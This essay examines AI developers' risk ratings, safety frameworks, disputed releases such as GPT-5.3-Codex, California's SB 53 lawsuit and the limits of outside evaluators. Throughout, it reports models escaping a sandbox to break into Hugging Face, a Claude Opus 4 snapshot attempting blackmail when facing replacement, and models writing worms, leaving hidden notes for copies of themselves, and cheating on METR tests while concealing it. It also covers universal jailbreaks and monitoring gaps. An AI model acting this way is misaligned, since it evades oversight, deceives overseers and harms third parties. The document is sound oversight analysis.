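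### Numbers and rules behind the words

In the Mythos Preview risk update, Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is "very low" but doesn't say what probability that stands for. It describes six ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in code or copying itself to an outside server. Under these it lists 21 factors that reduce the risk, rating 11 "moderate", 10 "weak" and none "strong". It doesn't give a rule for getting from these ratings to the conclusion.

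The conclusion may still be right. Three independent barriers that each stopped 90% of dangerous attempts would together let through only one in a thousand. But the barriers here are not fully independent, because one of them, the model's likely lack of any inclination to cause harm, appears under all six headings and rests largely on the same assessment of the model's behaviour. If that assessment is wrong, every pathway loses that barrier.

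The update rates how unlikely a model is to take actions that cause a very large increase in the likelihood of later major harms. Anthropic's example is an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, so if that likelihood were 2%, an action that raised it to 3% would count. Readers can also easily mistake this rating for an estimate of how unlikely the catastrophe itself is.

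Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in two senses. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the term refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence. For legal compliance, the term also covers single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A model could pose a very low risk of catastrophe in the first sense and a much higher risk in the second.

Anthropic considers "very low" accurate for its marginal risk, which is the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems. It also believes the phrase would describe the industry's total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Neither statement covers the total risk from the actual industry, where some developers may take fewer precautions.

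A numerical threshold can still require judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated research is met when a model compresses two years of AI progress into one. The company decided that Mythos Preview did not meet this threshold, mainly because staff who used the model every day found it nowhere near able to replace them. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model and admitted that the basis for it was hard to explain to others. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported a related rating of "very low" risk from automated research.

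### Decision rules in the published frameworks

A developer's safety framework might determine whether a model is released even if the risk rating does not. In their December 2025 evaluation, Stelling and colleagues looked for "if-then" rules. Such a rule might require the company to pause if a model solves a certain share of hacking tasks, unless its filters stop a certain share of attacks. An outsider could then check a release against the test results without knowing what the company means by "low".

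The study scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The researchers recorded supporting quotations and their reasons for each of the 780 scores. Totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of what one framework lacked already existed in another.

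Most companies left themselves discretion where a rule would matter most, writing that they "may consider" actions such as pausing development or would take them "as appropriate". Many promised to develop safeguards but did not say what those would be. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its promise. Stelling and colleagues concluded that such language makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it kept a commitment.

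The study takes its criteria from an earlier paper, whose lead author also worked on this one, and that paper drew them from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Readers who think those industries are a poor model for AI would give the scores less weight. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement, that they measured the presence of a commitment and not its quality, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The quotations are stronger evidence than the percentages, because anyone can see that "may consider" commits a company to very little.

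Samadi's analysis of system cards and similar release documents is a useful comparison but weaker evidence. It is one author's reading of eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, self-published without peer review, and it does not include GPT-5.3-Codex or the Mythos models. Samadi considers a document strong when an outsider can follow the reasoning from the tests to the threshold, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the release decision.

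Meta's report on Muse Spark does well by this standard. Meta found that the model probably posed a high chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and an acceptable one after them for use in its Meta AI product. This separates what the model can do from what the released product is likely to do, and specifies which product the second finding covers. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how well the safeguards work, so readers need to know how Meta tested them.

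OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" risk overall because that was the model's highest score in any category, for persuasion. This is a clear rule for combining ratings, which Anthropic's "very low" lacks. Even so, Samadi warns that readers may remember a label like "medium" and forget the threshold and test conditions behind it. This is plausible given how people read drug labels, but Samadi did not test it on readers.

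Google DeepMind reports in its short model card for Gemini 3 Pro that the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels, but it defines those levels in a separate report. The survey volunteers rarely opened a linked table, which suggests that few readers of the card will look for that report.

### The case for leaving out numbers

Anthropic gave no figure in its 2025 pilot report. It explained that the ways a model might cause a catastrophe were not understood well enough for the company to reach "a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate".

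A developer could add that there are no base rates. A cardiologist can count complications among thousands of earlier patients, but nobody has a comparable record of AI models and whether they caused catastrophes. A figure such as 0.2% would be a guess, but a releasing party might treat it as a measurement and use it to calculate expected gains and losses. Better tests would help, but Mythos Preview reached the top of many of Anthropic's most objective ones, so the company had to rely on trends in performance, which it called "highly noisy", and reports from its own staff, which it called "inherently subjective".

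These are good arguments against a single precise figure, but not against a range or a set of individual estimates. If one team's estimates run from 0.01% to 0.1% and another's from 0.01% to 10%, neither team has a consensus, but the second set should worry a releasing party much more. Kent learned how widely his colleagues' estimates differed only because he asked each of them for odds.

Words don't avoid the difficulty entirely either. To move a risk from "very low" to "low", a developer needs some idea of where the boundary lies. A developer that can't defend a number could still say what evidence would make it change the word and what it would then do differently. In the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic wrote that it would probably repeat its analysis for new training runs that could change the rating, but did not tie a change of rating to any particular restriction on release.

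Competition gives developers another reason to prefer words to numbers. A company that published a 0.5% chance of catastrophe while its rivals wrote "low" would probably look more dangerous, even if its models were safer. No developer has much reason to publish numbers first, so comparable figures will probably require a regulator or an industry-wide agreement.

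## Disputed release decisions at AI developers

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that, as a precaution, it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI denied this but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the case could become the first test of a law that makes AI companies follow the safety rules they publish.

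Both sides could read the same text, as in the invented argument over "The model is ready". But in this dispute, the same company had written the rule, applied it to its own model and then explained what it had meant by the rule.

### One row in a table

OpenAI has a table with neighbouring columns for each dangerous capability's threshold, associated risk and safeguards. The safeguards column for High cybersecurity includes protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use by OpenAI's own staff. These protections should catch a model that deceives people or works against its developer. The column contains no exception for any kind of model.

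The risk column describes two dangers. Attackers could use the model to automate and multiply cyberattacks. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", the model could also get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, which could leave the company unable to track the model's other risks. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out something like a serious cyberattack through a long series of actions without human direction.

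The Midas Project applied the safeguards column as written and concluded that the model needed the misalignment protections because OpenAI had treated it as High. OpenAI instead applied the risk column's condition about autonomy to the safeguards. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that readers might think every High cybersecurity model needed these protections. It said it had meant only models that also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions.

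The two sides therefore disagree about which models the requirement covers. There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's reading. The misalignment protections seem to address the second danger, which exists only if the model can act alone for long enough. Under the framework, staff are also supposed to choose safeguards by first identifying how the harm could plausibly occur. Soon after the framework appeared in April 2025, an outside reviewer noted that this point was unclear, so OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity in 2026.

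Two other passages support the Midas Project's reading. In a separate table, OpenAI lists a misalignment report as a potential response when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any tracked category. This already covers a model with High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, so the disputed line adds little on OpenAI's reading. OpenAI could answer that the line makes the report a requirement rather than a potential response.

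The other passage is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments that staff can use to show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm. This suggests that staff were supposed to argue the point with evidence in a safeguards report, not skip the report because they believed the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI could release a model that clearly lacked autonomy on either reading, but on the Midas Project's reading it would have had to prove the lack of autonomy first.

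Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also found it clear. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, so her account of this and other cases comes from the accuser.

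### A capability that OpenAI couldn't measure

Even on OpenAI's reading, the release complied with the rules only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" it in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench.

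The other results in the system card are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours.

However, the model needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass the simulated attacks, and the targets lacked the defences of a well-protected network. The government's experts may also have been directing the model as it worked. The security company Irregular separately tested whether the model could plan and carry out attacks in several stages, and the model solved none of the challenges. An honest assessor could reasonably have doubted that the model had long-range autonomy, but could hardly have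 ruled it out.

OpenAI wasn't certain whether the model had High cybersecurity capability or long-range autonomy. It assumed that the model had the cybersecurity capability, but it did "not yet have evidence" of long-range autonomy and assumed that it was absent. If OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would have needed the disputed safeguards even on its own reading of the framework. The disagreement about the threshold for autonomy therefore matters more than the disagreement about the table.

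A lack of evidence that a model has a capability is more reassuring when the tests were likely to detect it. Suppose that staff initially think there is a 30% chance that a model has long-range autonomy, and that their substitute tests would detect it 60% of the time and never give a false positive. If the tests find nothing, there is still about a 15% chance that the model has it. "We found no evidence" would be true, but it would be a poor reason to omit a safeguard against a severe harm.

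OpenAI could object that nobody could release a model if every unmeasured capability counted as present. This objection is fair if the precaution applies to every imaginable danger, but weaker for long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had singled out for further work ten months earlier. The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

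OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of its coding models for five months, and it took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not stop an action as it happened, and OpenAI wrote that it would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the framework did require such a report, OpenAI had in effect admitted that its monitoring did not meet the requirement.

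Apollo Research, which tested the model for OpenAI, found low but not zero rates of covert deception. It also found that the model was better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research, at least in short exercises where the testers told it to. OpenAI's argument about autonomy depended mainly on what the model could not do, and Apollo cautioned that such gains may weaken safety arguments of that kind.

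### How the qualifications disappeared

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", but left out the main qualification, that the label was a precaution. Fortune (2026) then understandably reported the label as a finding, writing that this was the first model OpenAI "believes is good enough" at coding and reasoning to enable real cyber harm.

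This mistake makes the model sound more dangerous than the evidence showed, so it would not by itself lead to a careless release. A sentence in the system card's introduction could do more harm. There, OpenAI wrote that treating the model as High meant "activating the associated safeguards". Gallagher contrasts this with the admission on page 29 about monitoring. An executive who read only the introduction would probably assume that all the safeguards for a High model were active, including those against misalignment.

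OpenAI also reports in the system card that it had outside testers spend 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get past a model's protections. Of their 21 submissions, six succeeded on all six prohibited requests and 14 succeeded on at least four. OpenAI judged these jailbreaks "not blocking", citing their nature and the other layers of protection, and committed to fixing them.

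"Not blocking" means that a problem does not prevent the release, so it gives a decision without the finding behind it. OpenAI published the counts, which many verdicts lack, but did not explain how many jailbreaks, or what kind, would have blocked the release. The testers had also worked with earlier models, the last of which was GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI expected that a newer model might change some results "but likely not significantly", which is a prediction about the released system rather than a test of it.

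The UK's AI Security Institute then found a universal jailbreak in about ten hours of manual work. The jailbreak succeeded on roughly 78% of requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI still cited the difficulty of finding such jailbreaks as a main reason for judging the remaining risk "sufficiently minimized". It also relied on detecting and banning people who used them, which may have been enough to reduce the risk to that level. If so, the judgment depended mostly on OpenAI's ability to catch attackers and much less on the filter the testers had examined.

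### What California's SB 53 requires

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required major AI companies to publish a safety framework and keep to it. According to Nolan, the framework must explain how the company will prevent catastrophic risks. Companies also must not make misleading statements about whether they comply.

SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the company. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, summed up the duty as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicating honestly about it. The company must follow its plan, though it may change it. Before the law, an ambiguous sentence in a framework mainly caused arguments among specialists, but now it can determine whether a company has acted illegally.

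In the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI described a gap in its monitoring. This disclosure made it harder to accuse the company of misleading the public, but it was also the best evidence that the company hadn't followed its framework. OpenAI maintained that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. A company that said nothing about its monitoring would have been harder to accuse of breaking its framework, though it would have deserved more suspicion.

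The timing of OpenAI's explanation also weakens its position. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Because OpenAI published its clarification with the release, it could choose a reading after it knew which one the model could satisfy. OpenAI may have intended that reading all along, but outsiders had only the published words. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it, though whether a court would treat a safety framework the same way is an open question.

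This release does not seem to have led to any ruling or fine under SB 53. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is unlikely to deter a company like OpenAI, which Gallagher reports was valued at $730 billion. Bad publicity probably harms it more. Even so, a law that penalises broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI could be accused of a violation only because it had written down a fairly specific safeguard, and a rival with a vaguer framework could have released the same model without dispute.

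Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already responded to this incentive. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. She describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding measures to them. The more detailed policy remained voluntary. If Anthropic now told a customer that a release "complies with our framework", the customer would need to ask which document it meant, since only the Frontier Compliance Framework is enforceable under the law.

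A company that expects to revise its methods every few months has good reason not to make every detail legally enforceable. Gallagher reports that the policy writer Dean Ball considers it arguably a strength that SB 53 is not prescriptive, because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to set the best standards. But neither point helps someone judge a particular release if the enforceable document contains little to compare it with.

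### Whether a model had become "Critical"

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger model that was not yet public had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several safety experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026). OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6 as "High".

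A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Johnston thought that on "a plain reading" the models had met the standard, since they had worked on their own over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he acknowledged that "all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the threshold might require more serious flaws than those the models used, such as ones that give an attacker control of an operating system's core.

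His doubt applies only to the first route. The second depends on whether Hugging Face counts as well defended, whether the attack was new or a combination of familiar techniques, and how general the models' goal was. An evaluator could reasonably find that the attack falls short on any of these points. The parties are arguing over what the wording of the threshold requires, not over a number.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the Critical standard. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review. Investigating before reaching a verdict is reasonable, but the earlier rating and its permissions stay in effect in the meantime. At the *Challenger* launch, the countdown continued for a similar reason despite Rockwell's unresolved doubt. A rule suspending the earlier rating during a serious investigation would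 remove this advantage of delay.

The consequences of a Critical verdict are unclear too. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, the halt could end once OpenAI had written these down, even if it hadn't put them into practice. Another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, which suggests that writing them down is not enough. OpenAI also didn't say whether the halt covers only the model in question or others of similar ability. Calvin asked whether OpenAI would have safeguards that met the Critical standard "before proceeding further".

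The attack also affected the February dispute. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, and Johnston argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy. If he is right, they needed misalignment safeguards under both readings of the framework, including OpenAI's. GPT-5.3-Codex was a different and probably weaker model, so this doesn't show that it had the same ability five months earlier. It does show how briefly a release can safely rely on a model lacking an ability.

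OpenAI later described stronger monitoring while preparing for critical cybersecurity capabilities in another model, Astra. It wrote that it was monitoring all of Astra's agentic uses, including training and evaluation, for risky actions and misalignment. An alert triggers a security response to review and interrupt high-risk activity. This addresses the weakness OpenAI had admitted in February, that its monitoring could detect misbehaviour but not prevent it.

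### Verdicts that would stop a release

A developer that promises to stop at a certain level of danger gives its own assessors a reason not to find that level. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, later wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Declaring otherwise could have meant a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

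His account is useful because he helped write the policy and was explaining why Anthropic had changed it, but it also suits a company that wanted fewer restrictions. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company could not make one-sided commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

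Dropping the commitment probably makes it easier for assessors to be honest, since reporting a dangerous capability no longer shuts down the company's main project. But the finding then matters less. The statement "the model has crossed the threshold" would have obliged the company to add safeguards or pause under the old policy, whereas under the new one executives may only consider it along with the competition. Readers who remember the old policy could easily give the new statement more force than it has.

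Gallagher cites two outsiders, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. But one policy change at one company is weak evidence for a general rule, and it doesn't establish whether a developer would ignore a specific finding that its model was about to cause serious harm.

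### Old tests and new models

A release can also be disputed because nobody outside the company knows which model its tests covered. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. According to Gallagher, the updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed in its safety framework to new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

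The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done further evaluations and that these had shown Deep Think to be "safe to launch". Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, and Google published a separate model card for it. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

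If Google's first answer was accurate, the dispute is about scope. A mode that lets the same model work longer on a problem can raise its score considerably, so the jump doesn't prove that Google had changed the underlying model. But Google's commitment depended on an increase in performance, whatever caused it, and more than doubling a score seems clearly material. If the Midas Project's inference is correct, Google's answer was also false, and better wording in the framework would not have prevented the misreporting.

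The later assurance that Deep Think was "safe to launch" may well have been true, but the Midas Project could not learn from it which risks Google had examined, what the results were, or why Google had needed further evaluations if the old ones already applied.

xAI's case is useful because the company had set a number. In its August 2025 framework, it undertook not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, Gallagher reports, it released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

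The 50% figure was unambiguous, and the score was far above it. xAI and its critics disagreed only about which models the limit covered. Gallagher argues that dishonesty may matter more in a programming model, because such models act on a computer with less supervision. xAI could answer that a question-and-answer test shows little about whether code works. Either argument would have been more convincing if it had appeared in the framework rather than after the release.

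xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just below the limit. Suppose the test had 1,000 questions. Chance alone would typically move a score near 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, so a second run could easily put the same model on the other side of the line. This doesn't make the limit useless, since any limit will produce close cases. But "below 50%" would give a releasing party little reason to trust this model more than one that scored 51%.

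### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of having "misled and endangered the public". He made these allegations "on information and belief", and no court had tested them when he filed.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes, while it knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He claims that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He also alleges that it broke its internal policies and learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has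 admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Like a readiness verdict, that last figure needs careful reading, because "loss of control" could cover both an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and a group of agents that broke into another company. Eighty minor incidents would support a much weaker case against OpenAI than eighty serious ones. Bonta complains that the company refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, which would help show how serious they were.

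OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, but Bonta accuses it of obstructing his investigation.

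Most of what Pusateri described happened after the attack, so it is much more relevant to whether the court needs to order changes than to whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were true. It is also a limited defence that other developers have the same problem, because the state's accusation concerns what OpenAI told people about its own controls.

Bonta mainly accuses OpenAI of misreporting, claiming that it knew its models were dangerous and its safeguards inadequate. But some of the allegedly deceptive statements could turn out to be true of only some models. The complaint distinguishes between the models OpenAI releases, which have safeguards, and experimental models, from which it says the company deliberately removes them. A statement such as "we build safeguards into our models" could be true of the released models but false of the experimental ones. A customer who used only released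 models might not think to ask about the experimental ones, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from that group.

The state is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, but an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law, so the framework may still matter. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky.

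California courts generally judge whether a statement is misleading by asking whether members of the public were likely to be deceived, so how readers understood it matters more than what its author meant. In February, OpenAI defended itself by explaining what it had meant by its framework. In this case, it may have to persuade a court that ordinary people would have understood its assurances the same way OpenAI did.

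## What outside evaluators and auditors vouch for

Developers also support their safety claims with the work of outside evaluators, which OpenAI has described in several ways. In its response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI wrote that government institutes and firms such as METR and Apollo Research provided "an additional layer of validation". *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines outside assessments as ones that "confirm or provide additional evidence" for OpenAI's claims. The company's later description of them, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), mentions only "additional evidence".

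The last version is the most accurate, because an evaluator who examines a safety claim may weaken it, while "validation" suggests that the claim has already passed. METR claimed less for the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, writing that it "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

### Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a copy saved partway through training. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in more strategic deception than any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests the snapshot tried to write self-spreading worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo didn't think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but advised against deploying "this model either internally or externally".

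Anthropic printed this advice in the system card when it released Opus 4 in May 2025. Strictly speaking, it had not overruled Apollo, because "this model" meant the snapshot Apollo tested. Anthropic attributed most of the deception to the snapshot's excessive obedience to harmful system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), and said it had not yet mitigated this problem when Apollo ran its tests. Most of those tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic still called the increase in deception over Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, highly concerning.

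Apollo's advice therefore did not cover the released version, but Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on that version, so nobody had shown that it would pass them. Anthropic relied instead on its own judgement, based on similar scenarios of its own, that the final model's behaviour was "roughly in line with other deployed models".

That judgement was also only a comparison, and it applied to a limited set of scenarios. In a different test, Anthropic gave Opus 4 emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values, and it did so more often than earlier models. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few alternatives, so the result doesn't contradict its belief about Apollo's tests, but it does mean that "roughly in line" can't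 be read as a general statement about the model.

A short account of this episode could mislead in either direction. "Apollo advised against releasing Claude Opus 4" leaves out which version Apollo tested. "Apollo tested Claude Opus 4 before its release" is true, but it sounds as if Apollo approved the release. Rerunning Apollo's tests on the final model would have given both Anthropic and its critics stronger evidence to cite.

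An evaluator who tests only the final version of a model could correctly clear it even if it had done damage months earlier. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argued that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks come from a developer's internal use of a model, often long before release, and many depend on the controls around the model as much as on the model itself.

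### What METR agreed with

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low". Bowman and colleagues released two reviews alongside it, one internal and one independent review by METR. In the summary of its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from both models was "low". In a table, it agreed that the risk from deploying Opus 4 was "very low", and in the text below the tables, it called the risk from "internal usage" of Opus 4 very low.

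METR probably meant the same thing each time. But less than a year later, Anthropic took a move from "very low" to "low" as a real increase in risk, so anyone who cites METR's agreement has to choose between wordings that Anthropic now treats as different.

The agreement also covered only sabotage by a misaligned model, not other dangers such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon. "METR agreed that the risk was low" is therefore accurate only if the listener knows which risk is meant.

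METR sorted its objections by how much they threatened the conclusion, and its published review listed nine minor, three significant and no critical ones. An earlier draft had 17 minor and six significant objections, and Anthropic's revisions dealt with many of them. One remaining objection was that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal "instinctively", without writing out any reasoning that a monitor could catch. Another was that Anthropic was too confident in saying that the model had not recognised its alignment tests as tests.

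METR thought neither problem created a significant risk, largely because Opus 4 was not very capable. It extended its agreement to other models within the pilot report's stated scope, but this reasoning would not apply to a much more capable model.

During the review, METR's questions also led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that Anthropic had not trained the model to keep misaligned thoughts out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of such training pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the amount might not have been negligible.

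METR could not check everything, however. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but had interviewed only one by publication. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. METR wrote that it understood this review as a check for confidential information, and that Anthropic made no changes.

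A review also applies to a particular draft. METR's 2025 conclusions concerned the version it received on October 26, two days before publication. In March 2026, METR (2026) prominently dated the drafts it had reviewed. It reviewed the February 11 version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a second review of a version dated March 3, and promised another if the public text changed in ways that affected its opinion. In May, METR reviewed only the automated research section of a broader Anthropic risk report. "METR has reviewed our risk report" would fairly describe the March work but overstate the May work.

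### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, but detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code containing details of the expected answer.

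The result depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these estimates a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answers as doing the work, and gives a figure far beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more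 than five years of full-time work.

A journalist or a sales team could quote any of the three figures and truthfully attribute it to METR. Quoting 11 hours would make the model seem less capable, while quoting 270 hours would make it seem far ahead of its rivals.

METR said it did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, or that the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR formed this opinion independently, but it relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

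Weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and experts argued over whether it had become "Critical" in cybersecurity. Someone defending the earlier "High" rating could have cited METR's finding that the model was below the Critical level, but that finding was about self-improvement and had no bearing on hacking.

METR's comments on alignment are just as easy to misuse. METR focused on capabilities but noted that the model sometimes cheated and concealed its misbehaviour. OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, which METR called "a reassuring sign" about the company's ability to detect misalignment. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. An executive skimming these comments might take "reassuring" to mean that METR had found the model well behaved.

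In a footnote, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI had reviewed and approved the text, and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on its confidential information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for secrets, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone in response to the review. A reader who trusts METR can accept this account, but the contract would have allowed a much less honest report.

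Government evaluators' findings are limited by their test conditions too. On August 3, the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had in some cases gone beyond the permitted scope of a routine cyber evaluation. The Institute had run the evaluation in controlled environments that mimicked real networks. The incident is good evidence that the models can ignore limits, but the Institute would need other tests to estimate how often customers would see this in a released product with its usual safeguards.

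### Four assessors inside OpenAI

METR concluded from its work on GPT-5.6 Sol that tests shortly before a release cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade its developer's monitoring. Evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems to establish that. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI announced the arrangements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It summarised their purpose as independently evaluating "model alignment, safeguards, and monitoring systems", though the individual assignments are narrower.

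| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to subvert controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a further assessment of monitoring has only preliminary agreement |
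| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a score instead of doing the task) | Six weeks from early December; a public report on released models only |
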